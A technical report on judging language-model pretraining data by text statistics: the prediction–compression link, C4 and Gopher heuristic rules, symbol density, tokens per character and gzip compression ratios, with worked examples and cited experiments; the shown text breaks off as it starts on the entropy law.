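# Judging language-model training data by text statistics: compression ratio, perplexity, syntactic depth and symbol density

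## What text statistics measure and what "quality" means here

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers pretrain it by passing trillions of words through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Most of those words come from web pages. Developers can't train on every page, so they have to choose among billions of documents. They often choose by a text statistic, a number computed from a document or a corpus and used as a stand-in for its value as training data. Examples include how far a page compresses and the share of hash signs on it.

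### Pretraining, tokens and loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain, its basic job is to produce a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The prediction loss at that point is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that does come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 costs 4.6. For a whole text the losses add up, in the formula that Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, use:

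L(x₁ … xₙ) = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Pretraining searches for parameters that make this sum small. Developers then measure the model's held-out loss, which is its prediction error on text kept out of training, and its downstream performance, which is how well it does on tasks such as question answering.

Training data usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). At one minute per page, a person would need about 4,000 years to read it. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list the best-known open training datasets and observe that they all start from this archive and compete on filtering. Models are trained on very large amounts of text, 20.7 trillion tokens for the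 one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026).

Grading every page with a large model would take too much compute, so Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, grade 460,000 pages for educational value, and then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Even the small classifier took 6,000 hours on H100s, which are high-end graphics processors (GPUs), to process 15 trillion tokens. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) timed two classifiers on 100 billion tokens. One that used simple word and phrase features took 30 minutes, while a neural network with 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, took 1,290 minutes.

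### Quality as an effect on a model

*Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models* (2024) calls text quality "a fairly ambiguous one", and in practice the term covers different things. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) counts factual errors, bad grammar and inconsistent formatting as low quality, and also includes newer measures of how useful the text is for training.

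In this report, the quality of a text depends only on its effect as training data. Text is good for a given model, training budget and task if training on it improves the model's performance at that task. If the budget covers only part of the pool (the documents from which training data are selected), a document has to improve performance more than the one it replaces would. If there is budget left over, training on the document only has to give better performance than leaving it out.

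Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the same documents can be bad training data for a small model and good for a larger one. They drew a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it, and trained models of several sizes on each for many passes. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing as well when trained on the raw sample as on four of the five filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the raw sample than with any filtered version once they had trained long enough.

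This result concerns held-out loss and very long training. The same group projects that training on a full pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They expect filtering to keep helping anyone with less compute than that.

It follows that quality does not belong to a text on its own, which makes it awkward to write down as a single number. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) tries, with a formula for the loss:

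L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the quality of the data, with Q = 1 for fully clean text. The other letters are constants to fit by experiment. The formula is useful for weighing data quantity against quality. But N has its own term, so any two datasets keep the same ranking at every model size, and the formula can't describe the reversal that Mohri and colleagues saw.

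Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tie quality to the training procedure instead. They call a clean dataset "better data-conditioned" than a dirty one, for a given learning rule and n training examples, if a model trained on n clean examples predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on n dirty ones. This is a demanding test because the second model is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. With a perfect training procedure, the first model could never predict that data better. They made data of known quality by scrambling the tokens of a growing share of documents, and the cleaner versions mostly passed. Subsets ranked by a quality classifier, a model trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text, did not show this ordering, although selecting data with such classifiers did raise models' scores on school science questions.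 A classifier's score can therefore be useful to a developer who cares about a particular task, even if it doesn't measure cleanliness in general.

Quality in this sense is separate from good prose. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order to the sample, and this improved the 330-million-parameter model at every dose except the largest, which was eight times the size of the original sample. The 15-million-parameter model got worse. Style can also make a page seem more valuable than it is. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia raises its score from a classifier meant to detect educational value.

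A false text can also look like good data. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" has almost the same length, symbols and grammar as the correct sentence, yet Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on it often enough to learn the wrong capital. They looked for such contradictions in web documents matched by keyword to astronomy exam questions. A language model acting as judge found an average of 2.03 documents that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. This was a brief check on a few subjects, but it suggests that plain contradiction is rare.

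Safety and quality can even conflict. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues argue that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations and makes toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards. Developers who want to exclude such text need a separate tool, such as the prohibited-content classifier in the *JoyAI-LLM Flash* pipeline, which runs apart from the quality models.

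### Filtering and profiling

A statistic can be used to filter a corpus, by deciding document by document what to keep, or to profile it, by describing it or comparing it with another. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (2024) uses compression ratio for profiling. It divides a whole dataset's original size by its compressed size to measure how repetitive the dataset is. Penedo and colleagues used profiling to find filters. They trained models on two versions of the same 2013 crawl to learn which version was better, then computed more than 50 statistics on both. Where the distributions differed, they looked for a range of values in which the worse version had more documents. This gave them 16 candidate cut-offs.

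A statistic that is useful for profiling a whole corpus can fail as a filter for individual documents. Suppose a corpus holds ten thousand copies of one well-written page. The corpus as a whole has a very high compression ratio, provided the compressor can look back far enough, so a profile reveals the duplication. Each copy alone has an ordinary ratio, so a filter that scores one document at a time keeps all ten thousand.

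### Four families of statistic

Text statistics fall into four families. Surface counts tally characters, words, lines and repeated phrases. Compression statistics measure how much a general-purpose compression program such as gzip shrinks a text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict for a reference model, which is used only to score documents. Sentence-structure statistics require a parser, a program that works out the grammatical tree of each sentence. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) instead sorts fifteen candidate statistics into six groups, with readability formulas as a separate group.

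The computing times in the table are calculated from published speeds for a document of 1,000 words, taken as 6,000 bytes or 1,300 tokens. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering a corpus of 6 billion tokens took 15 minutes using token frequencies and 216 GPU-hours using perplexity from a reference model of 137 million parameters. The project page of Zstandard, a compression program, gives its speed on a desktop computer as 510 megabytes a second, against 95 for zlib, the library that does gzip's kind of compression. The documentation of spaCy, a parsing library, gives its speed as about 10,000 words a second on an ordinary processor, or 684 with a larger neural network.

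| Family | Computed from | Time for 1,000 words | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface counts | Characters, words, lines, repeated phrases | About 0.2 milliseconds | Meaning, and most of word order: a shuffled page has the same word counts |
| Compression | Repeated strings of bytes | 0.01 to 0.06 milliseconds, plus a fixed overhead | Meaning; text repeated across separate documents; the difference between rich text and random letters |
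| Perplexity | Probabilities from a reference model | About 0.17 GPU-seconds | Truth; the worth of text unlike the reference model's own training data |
| Sentence structure | Grammatical trees from a parser | 0.1 to 1.5 seconds | Whether a well-formed sentence has any content; pages without sentences, such as tables and code |

Small differences in processing time add up over a whole crawl. If every page of the August 2026 crawl held 1,000 words, zlib would need about 40 processor-hours to process them all, the faster parser about 60,000, and the perplexity model about 100,000 GPU-hours. Compression and counting take far less compute than the rest of the pipeline. Gowtham and colleagues measured between 47 and 301 processor-hours per terabyte of input for three complete preprocessing pipelines.

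### Why prediction and compression are the same problem

Compression and perplexity look like unrelated measurements, but both rest on an idea that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Take a source that emits only the symbols A and B, A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, each independent of the last. Its entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Under Shannon's source coding theorem, no code that allows the message to be recovered exactly can use fewer bits per symbol than this on average. An ideal coder uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p, which here means 0.415 bits for an A and 2 bits for a B. The average is 3/4 × 0.415 + 1/4 × 2, or 0.811 bits. Writing 0 for A and 1 for B uses 1 bit per symbol.

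A coder can't write down 0.415 of a bit, so arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, codes the message as a whole. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives the lower three quarters to A and the upper quarter to B. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, then divides that part in the same proportions for the next symbol. After AAAB, the interval runs from 0.316 to 0.422. Its width, 0.105, is the probability of the message, and minus the base-2 logarithm of that is 3.25 bits. The coder then writes down a binary fraction that stays inside the interval whatever digits follow it. The shortest one here is 0.01011, which takes five digits after the point, more than the plain code needs for this short message. But rounding adds at most two bits per message, however long the message is, and a typical run of 1,000 symbols fits in about 813 bits.

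Now suppose the coder has the probabilities the wrong way round, 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. It uses 2 bits for every A, and the average rises to 1.60 bits, so poor prediction makes the file longer. This average, with symbols drawn from the real source and code lengths set by the coder's probabilities, is the cross-entropy. Apart from the unit, it is the loss that developers minimise in pretraining. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain that a language model combined with an arithmetic coder becomes a compressor, and that any compressor, including gzip, becomes a predictor if a compressed length of ℓ bits is read as a probability of 2^−ℓ.

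They also tested this on a billion bytes of Wikipedia, cut into chunks of 2,048 bytes. Gzip reached a compression ratio of 2.1 (3.1 without the cutting), and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reached 11.2. The Llama 2 figure leaves out the model itself, which takes up about 14 times as much space as the file. That makes it impractical as a replacement for gzip on a laptop, but the ratio is still a valid measure of how well the model predicts the text.

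In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) put losses and file sizes on one scale, bits per byte. This is the loss per token divided by ln 2, which converts it to bits, and then by the average number of bytes in a token. With their tokenizer, a token of web text averages 3.92 bytes, so a loss of 2.6 comes to 0.96 bits per byte. Since a byte is eight bits, that is a compression ratio of 8/0.96, or about 8.3. They also point out that the loss can never reach zero, because a writer always has some freedom in what to write next.

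Despite this equivalence, compression ratio and perplexity are not interchangeable. gzip can exploit only repetition within each document, while a reference model also uses patterns learned from its training data. A short, fluent paragraph with no repetition therefore compresses poorly with gzip but has low perplexity under the model. *Beyond Random Sampling* computed rank correlations among its fifteen statistics, cut the list to six, and kept both compression ratio and perplexity.

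Shannon's theorem is also unrelated to a text's value as training data. A page that repeats one line has almost no entropy per symbol and a page of random letters has about the maximum for letters, but a model learns little from either. Useful text falls somewhere between the two, and finding where takes experiments.

### The order of work

To build a filter, developers first compute the statistic on a sample of the pool and look at how its values are distributed. They then choose cut-offs, which determine the retention rate, the share of documents or tokens that the filter keeps. To test these guesses, they train small models on the text before and after filtering, with everything else equal, and compare downstream performance. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 candidate cut-offs this way and kept three. This step takes the most compute. Across their whole project, they trained more than 70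 models, using an estimated 80,000 H100-hours, over 13 times what their classifier needed to score the entire dataset.

Someone then has to read a sample of the removed documents, because an average score can rise even when a filter removes all the poetry or all the code. The last step is to compare the filter with other statistics, a trained quality classifier, random removal of the same amount of text and, for a large model with a long training run, no filter at all.

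## Counting symbols, words and repeated phrases

Most pipelines start with surface counts because they take little compute. The rules usually set a cut-off on a ratio, for example dropping a page that has too many hash signs per word. Many pipelines still use two early sets of these rules, one from 2019 and one from 2021, often with the original cut-offs.

### The C4 rules

A team at Google wrote the first set to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 crawl. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), most of the extracted text was gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus and error messages.

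Some of the rules apply to single lines and keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They also delete any line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carried a warning to turn JavaScript on. Other rules remove the whole page if it has fewer than five sentences or contains a word from a public list of obscenities, the dummy text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket. The bracket rule is meant to remove code, and a single bracket is enough to remove a page of any length.

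The team also removed repeated three-sentence passages and any page that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. About 750 gigabytes remained, less than 4% of the around 20 terabytes of text in a month's crawl at the time, though the language filter must account for a good part of the reduction.

Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule removes 30% of tokens. They replaced it with a rule that drops a whole page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, which removes 10.14% of tokens.

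### The Gopher rules

The second set comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its language model Gopher. The team chose simple rules that people could understand over a classifier trained on "gold" text such as Wikipedia, which might have filtered out certain dialects and ways of writing. They added rules against repetition because repetitive pages tended to be uninformative and may encourage language models to get stuck repeating themselves, as they often do.

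A page fails if it breaks any one of the rules in the table. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. The last column gives the share of tokens each rule removed when *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) applied the same limits to 3.6 billion tokens of web text.

| What the rule computes | A page fails if the result is | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
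| Number of words | below 50, or above 100,000 | 0.63%, 1.95% |
| Mean characters per word | below 3, or above 10 | 0.02%, 0.21% |
| Hash signs ÷ words, and ellipses ÷ words | above 0.1 for either | 0.02% |
| Lines starting with a bullet ÷ lines | above 0.9 | 0.07% |
| Lines ending with an ellipsis ÷ lines | above 0.3 | 1.25% |
| Words with at least one letter ÷ words | below 0.8 | 0.26% |
| Stop words present (the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with) | below 2 | 0.05% |
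| Duplicate lines ÷ lines | above 0.30 | 6.74% |
| Characters in duplicate lines ÷ characters | above 0.20 | 6.22% |
| Duplicate paragraphs ÷ paragraphs | above 0.30 | 5.99% |
| Characters in duplicate paragraphs ÷ characters | above 0.20 | 5.75% |
| Characters in the most frequent 2-, 3- or 4-gram ÷ characters | above 0.20, 0.18 or 0.16 | 0.30% |
| Characters in all duplicate 5-, 6-, 7-, 8-, 9- or 10-grams ÷ characters | above 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 or 0.10 | 13.00% |

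Later pipelines sometimes use the same name for a different calculation. The original stop-word rule requires a page to contain at least two of the eight stop words. Mohri and colleagues describe the rule as requiring two occurrences, so a page whose only stop word is "the", used twice, passes their version but may fail the original.

The word-length rule also varies. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text, lists the version in the open dataset Dolma, which uses the median word length instead of the mean. A page with 45 four-letter words and five 100-character web addresses has a mean word length of 13.6, which is over the limit of 10, but a median of 4.

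### Which characters count as symbols

"Symbol density" can refer to several different counts. The Gopher rule looks at only two symbols, the hash sign and the ellipsis, and gives each its own ratio:

symbol-to-word ratio = occurrences of the symbol / number of words

A page with 200 words and 24 hash signs has a ratio of 24/200, or 0.12, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, so it fails. A page with 200 words, 12 hash signs and 12 ellipses has a ratio of 0.06 for each symbol and passes. A program that added the two counts together would get 0.12 and remove the page. Asterisks, dollar signs and brackets don't count.

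"Word" also needs a definition, because a program that splits text at spaces will count a free-standing hash sign as a word. A page with 200 ordinary words and 21 free-standing hash signs has a symbol-to-word ratio of 21/200 = 0.105 if the hash signs don't count as words and 21/221 = 0.095 if they do, so it fails under the first definition and passes under the second.

Dividing the number of symbols by characters instead of words gives a much smaller ratio. At six characters per word, including the space, a 200-word page has about 1,200 characters, so 24 hash signs make up only 2% of it. Alongside the Gopher rule, Gowtham and colleagues require that no more than 25% of a page's characters be something other than letters and digits. Whether spaces count toward this limit matters, because they make up about a sixth of ordinary English text. The same pipeline has a separate 25% limit for whitespace.

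*KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean language model, uses four separate rules to filter pages. The first removes pages with too many words made only of digits or symbols. The second removes pages in which letters and digits make up too little of the text. The third removes pages with too many of certain symbols per word. The fourth removes pages where many lines end in an ellipsis, whether written as three full stops or as the single character "…".

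A page can pass one of these checks and fail another. A bare list of prices passes the Gopher symbol rule because it has no hash signs or ellipses, but it fails the rule that at least 80% of words must contain a letter, because few of its words do.

### Measuring repetition within a page

The simplest measure of repeated phrases is the distinct n-gram ratio, the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the number of all its n-grams. A text of w words has w − n + 1 n-grams. Take this advertisement:

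*cheap shoes online, cheap shoes here, cheap shoes now, cheap shoes today*

The text has 12 words and therefore eleven 2-grams. "Cheap shoes" occurs four times and the other seven 2-grams occur once each, so there are eight different 2-grams and the ratio is 8/11, or 0.73. All ten 3-grams are different, so for n = 3 the ratio is 1, the same as for text with no repetition. A filter that uses only one value of n can easily miss a repeated phrase shorter than n.

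Other definitions give quite different numbers for the same text. The Gopher rule for the most frequent 2-gram counts characters. If we ignore spaces and commas, the four copies of "cheap shoes" take up 40 of the 58 letters, or 0.69, far above the limit of 0.20. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), on a multilingual training set, divides the total occurrences of repeated n-grams by the total number of n-grams. For 2-grams that gives 4/11, or 0.36.

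The distinct n-gram ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because phrases such as "of the" recur in any long text. A single cut-off for all pages would therefore penalize long pages most. The share of characters in the most frequent phrase varies less with length. In a novel, "of the" takes up about the same small share of the first ten pages as of the whole book.

In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) computed the proportion of distinct words, 2-grams and 3-grams in a collection of about a million library books. They published the figures for others to use but chose not to judge the collection's quality by them, because vocabulary measures can mislead across languages and kinds of text.

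The Gopher rules limit the share of a page's characters that can be inside repeated n-grams. The limit falls from 0.15 for 5-grams to 0.10 for 10-grams. Every character inside a repeated 6-gram is also inside a repeated 5-gram, so the share can't grow as n grows. If all six limits were 0.15, the 5-gram rule would catch every page that the others catch, so the rules for longer n-grams need lower limits to have any effect.

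Lines and paragraphs have two rules each, for a similar reason. If seven of a page's 20 lines are copies of a ten-character menu entry, 35% of its lines are duplicates, which is enough to fail. But if the other 13 lines have 100 characters each, the copies make up only 5% of the characters. A page with one very long passage pasted in twice has few duplicate lines but many duplicate characters.

### What the rules remove in practice

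Gowtham and colleagues found that the repetition rules removed far more tokens than the other rules. The rule for duplicate 5- to 10-grams removed 13% of the tokens, while the symbol rule removed about 0.02%.

Gowtham and colleagues also used the three rules that Penedo and colleagues added for FineWeb. The rule against pages with too many short lines removed 3.59% of tokens, close to the 3.73% it removed in FineWeb. The punctuation rule removed 5.00%, about half as much as in FineWeb. The third rule limits the fraction of characters in duplicate lines. Penedo and colleagues halved the Gopher limit to 0.1 and lost 12.47% of tokens, while Gowtham and colleagues list a limit of 0.01 and lost 23.03%. Another rule, on the number of line breaks, removed 23.16%.

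These percentages add up to about 109% for the full list of rules, yet half of the tokens remained, so many pages must break several rules at once. A row in the table therefore doesn't show how much text would come back if a developer dropped that rule alone.

How much a rule removes also depends on earlier processing steps. Web pages come as HTML, so a program has to extract the text first. Gowtham and colleagues tried several of these programs and then ran the same filters. With jusText, 49.96% of the tokens remained, compared with only 19.44% with Resiliparse. jusText uses stop words to decide which paragraphs to keep, which probably explains why the stop-word rule removed almost nothing afterwards. Mohri and colleagues started from Resiliparse text in all languages, where the stop-word rule alone removed 49.6% of tokens and the repetition rules alone removed 54.7%.

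Dolma's rule against any token or sequence that repeats more than 100 times removed only 0.003% of characters, so *DeGenTWeb* left it out. *DeGenTWeb* also applied the Gopher rules only after deleting lines without final punctuation, because page footers and other boilerplate were causing good pages to fail.

*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to many languages, keeps the limit of 0.1 on characters in duplicate lines for every language. It sets most of the Gopher limits separately for each language, including those for word length, words without letters and repeated n-grams.

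### Tokens per character

A newer measure of density uses the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, instead of a list of symbols. A tokenizer has tokens for common words and parts of words, so ordinary prose needs fewer tokens for its length than serial numbers, garbled text or strings of odd symbols.

Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, turned this into a filter at IBM. While reading low-quality documents that their other measures had let through, they noticed that documents of similar length had very different token counts. They defined two ratios:

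tokens per character = number of tokens / number of characters

tokens per byte = number of tokens / size in bytes

Low-quality documents tended to lie at both ends of the distribution, so the filter needs an upper and a lower limit. A very low ratio can come from long rows of dashes or spaces, which many tokenizers encode as a single token. The two ratios had similar distributions in this English dataset, and the final recipe uses only tokens per character. They would differ more in scripts such as Chinese, where a character usually takes three bytes.

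A limit on tokens per byte chosen for one tokenizer may not suit another. In *Scaling Language Models*, Gopher's tokenizer averages 0.23 tokens per byte on text from C4 (4.41 bytes per token) and 0.48 on code from GitHub (2.07 bytes per token), about twice as many. With GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary, the figure for C4 hardly changes, but the figure for code drops to 0.43.

The IBM team used looser limits for pages on science, education, technology and medicine, where the distributions were different. When they treated personal finance the same way, the models got worse.

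To test the filter, they trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on 35 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on filtered FineWeb. The average score on eight tasks was 51.94 without the filter and 52.85 with it (52.78 elsewhere in the paper). This is one of the few experiments that isolate a single text statistic, but the gain is small and they trained only one model on each dataset. In another of their comparisons, with three models per dataset, FineWeb scores had a standard deviation of 0.39. They had also picked the filter's limits that did best in such tests, which makes the result look a little better than if they had fixed the limits in advance.

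Under the final recipe, a page can fail the limits on this ratio and still be kept. It has to satisfy at least one of two quality classifiers, and then either a readability limit or the limits on tokens per character. In tests with three models each, this recipe scored 51.66, against 51.18 for a version that required a page to pass all three kinds of filter. The standard deviations were 0.19 and 0.53, so the advantage is uncertain, but the recipe also scored higher in tests with 7-billion-parameter models.

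Cargnelutti and colleagues measure tokens per word instead. Their "tokenizability" score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how close a book comes to 1.25 tokens per word with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. English books that scored below 30 were mainly tables, graphs and sheet music, which the scanning software had turned into jumbled text. With the books grouped by language, the average score rose by 4.6 points after the team repaired the scanned text, for example by rejoining hyphenated words and removing page numbers. The repairs removed less than 1% of characters.

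That makes the score useful for finding bad scans, but the team didn't train any models to see whether it predicts a book's value as training data. The target of 1.25 is also specific to one tokenizer. The whole collection is 248 billion tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 312 billion with Mixtral's.

### Training models with and without the rules

The share of text that a rule removes doesn't show whether removing it helped, and for most of the Gopher limits there is little evidence either way. The DeepMind team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5-gigabyte samples of text from each stage of their pipeline. Adding the quality rules lowered the loss substantially on all three test sets, but the team added the rules all at once. *Scaling Language Models* doesn't compare a symbol limit of 0.1 with any other value, or requiring letters in 80% of words with requiring them in 70%.

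Penedo and colleagues write that earlier rules came mainly from inspecting data. The limit of 0.1 hash signs per word, for example, was set by judgement and reused in later pipelines, but neither the original paper nor Blu-WERP tests it. Gowtham and colleagues trained models to compare text extractors, deduplication methods and classifiers, but for the individual rules they report only how many tokens each removed.

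Later papers test rules more often, but still mostly in groups. Penedo and colleagues found that their three added rules together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1% in training runs of 28 billion tokens. *FineWeb2* compares ways of setting the limits by training models, one group of rules at a time.

Mohri and colleagues trained models on text filtered by only one type of rule. Both the stop-word rule and the repetition rules helped their smallest model. But the experiment also included other datasets, among them the unfiltered sample, and for any given amount of computing, at least two of these gave a lower loss than the text filtered by the repetition rules.

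Language probably explains part of this. The test sets were in English, but an English filter kept only 28.2% of the sample. The stop-word rule removes most text in other languages and the repetition rules don't, so much of the training data left after repetition filtering was in languages the tests didn't cover. The repetition rules might do better in a pipeline that filters by language first, as most English pipelines do.

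## Measuring redundancy with a compressor

The Gopher rules use a separate limit for each kind of repetition, from duplicate paragraphs down to 2-grams. A compression program finds repeats of any length from a few characters up, and the compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) reflects them in a single number.

### How gzip shrinks a text

gzip works in two steps, which Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, sets out in detail. The first step, LZ77, replaces repeated strings with back-references. At each position the program searches the previous 32 kilobytes for the longest string that matches the text ahead. If it finds a match of at least three characters, it writes two numbers, the length of the match and its distance back. Otherwise it writes the character itself, a "literal".

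The phrase "buy now " repeated three times makes 24 characters, counting spaces. The first eight characters match nothing earlier, so they become eight literals. The other 16 become a single reference with length 16 and distance 8. The reference can copy 16 characters when only eight exist because the decompressor copies one character at a time. When it reaches the ninth, the first one it copied is already in the output.

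The second step, Huffman coding, gives short codes to frequent symbols and long codes to rare ones. Suppose one symbol makes up half of a text, another a quarter, and two more an eighth each. With the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average is 1.75 bits per symbol, compared with 2 for a fixed-length code. Every symbol takes a whole number of bits, so Huffman coding usually saves a little less than arithmetic coding. On a text with only two symbols, it saves nothing.

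gzip can build a code table for each text or use a standard table from the specification, which is cheaper for a text this short. With the standard table, the eight literals take 64 bits, the reference takes 14, and the markers for the start and end take 10. That makes 88 bits, or 11 bytes. The gzip file format then adds an 18-byte header and trailer, so 24 bytes have become 29 and the ratio is 0.83. (The usual programs produce 30 bytes, because they never refer back to the very first character of a file.) If the phrase occurs a thousand times instead of three, the ratio is close to 100 even with the standard table.

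### Choices that change the ratio

Some authors divide the compressed size by the original size, so a "low compression ratio" can mean that a text is either hard or easy to compress. Taking the inverse converts a single figure, such as 0.25 to 4, but does not correctly convert an average. If two pages of equal size have ratios of 2 and 4, the average ratio is 3, but the inverses, 0.5 and 0.25, average 0.375, which converts to 2.67.

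A developer can compress each document separately, or join them and compress the whole corpus to detect text copied across documents. The compressor limits how far apart detectable copies can be. gzip's 32-kilobyte window holds about 5,000 words, so it misses any copy further back. Zstandard and LZMA can match text many megabytes back. bzip2 rearranges the text in blocks of up to 900 kilobytes instead of using a window.

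A document's length strongly affects its compression ratio. In a short document, the compressor has little earlier text to refer back to, and the header and trailer make up more of the output. If the contents of a 100-character text compress to 70 bytes, the ratio is 1.43 without the header and trailer and 1.14 with them. The shortage of earlier text still matters in longer documents, which is why gzip's ratio on Wikipedia fell from 3.1 to 2.1 when Delétang and colleagues cut the text into 2,048-byte chunks. Filtering by compression ratio therefore also filters partly by length. To avoid this, a developer can compress a fixed-size piece of each document, or compare documents only with others of similar length.

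Encoding also affects the compression ratio. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each in UTF-8, the usual encoding, and the first byte is nearly always one of two values. This makes Russian text more compressible than English for reasons unrelated to its content. Ratios drop if the input is tokens instead of bytes, because the tokenizer has already shortened the common strings. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports a ratio of about 2.5 for gzip on the raw bytes of its training corpus. *zip2zip++* (2026), which applies LZW, a related method, to tokens, reports 1.31 for a mixture of web text, mathematics and code.

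### Why both ends of the scale are suspect

Keyword spam, navigation menus and error logs compress very well, but so do many useful texts, such as tables, legal forms and songs with a chorus. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) found that samples of code in several programming languages all compressed considerably better than natural language. A filter that removes the most compressible documents will therefore remove code first, unless the developer sets a separate limit for it.

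A text's layout can affect its compression ratio more than its subject does. *zip2zip++* reports a ratio of 1.45 for its training mixture of dialogues built from templates and 1.31 for its pretraining mixture, even though a fifth of the pretraining mixture was code. It attributes the higher ratio to repeated templates and mathematical markup.

Random strings, at the other end, contain almost no repeats. Gzip still shrinks them, because Huffman coding uses only about 4.8 bits for each of 26 equally common letters, instead of the 8 bits each takes in the file. This alone gives random lowercase letters a ratio of about 1.7. Random hexadecimal digits, as in a list of file checksums, need 4 bits each, which gives a ratio of 2, close to the Wikipedia chunks' average of 2.1.

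A lower limit strict enough to catch the checksums would therefore also remove many good short articles. Fluent machine-written text can compress even less than human text. A looser limit can still catch images encoded as base64 text, which uses 64 characters and has a ratio of about 1.33. To catch the rest, a developer needs another statistic, such as the share of words that contain a letter or the number of tokens per character.

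### A corpus full of copies

Compression ratio is more reliable for profiling a whole corpus. Lazem and Teahan (2026) compared it with an independent measurement in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* A 70-billion-parameter language model generated their corpus by reading 167,034 published patient case reports and extracting diagnoses, medications, question-answer pairs, and other items. The output totaled 2.51 billion tokens.

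Because they knew how the pipeline had built each record, they could trace every token to its origin. Only 10.9% of the tokens were new text, meaning the first copy of each case report and the first occurrence of each generated string. Another 67.5% were further copies of the case reports, which the pipeline had attached to the extracted items as context. Repeated generated strings made up 11.9%, and identifiers and labels made up the rest.

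They then split the text by origin and compressed each part with gzip, bzip2, LZMA and PPMD. Of the four, PPMD works most like a language model because it predicts each character from up to 16 preceding characters. The table gives the results as original size divided by compressed size.

| Text | gzip | bzip2 | LZMA | PPMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 16.9 | 18.9 | 32.3 | 23.3 |
| New text only | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
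| Copied case reports | 28.6 | 23.8 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Repeated generated strings | 6.3 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.3 |

With every compressor, the whole corpus had a compression ratio 2.7 to 4.7 times that of the new text alone. But the ratios themselves varied so much between compressors that the choice of compressor could easily hide a real difference between two corpora. For example, LZMA gave the new text a ratio of 6.8, which is higher than the ratio gzip gave the repeated strings.

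Shuffling the records hardly changed these results, despite gzip's small window, because a case report occurs on average 42.8 times within the output for a single patient. Most copies therefore stay close together even after shuffling. Duplicates in a web crawl can be billions of pages apart, and gzip would miss nearly all of them.

The ratio also can't distinguish copied text from text written in a uniform style. The pipeline wrote one summary per patient, with no copied text and almost no repeated strings. The summaries still compressed by 81%, a ratio of 5.3, because they share phrasing and structure. Someone who saw only that figure might search for duplicates that don't exist.

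To test whether the copies were harmful, Lazem and Teahan continued the pretraining of a clinical language model with 150 million parameters on 174.3 million words of either the raw corpus or the new text alone. They measured how well each version found disease names in medical abstracts using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over three runs, removing the redundant text raised the score from 0.672 to 0.701 on one test set and from 0.603 to 0.617 on the other. They had expected the largest gain on rare diseases but found no reliable gain there. The experiment shows that redundancy can waste a training budget, but it doesn't test compression ratio as a filter, because the researchers removed text based on its origin.

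### The entropy law

In *Entropy Law*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that a training set's compression ratio helps predict how well the trained model performs. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions with good answers.

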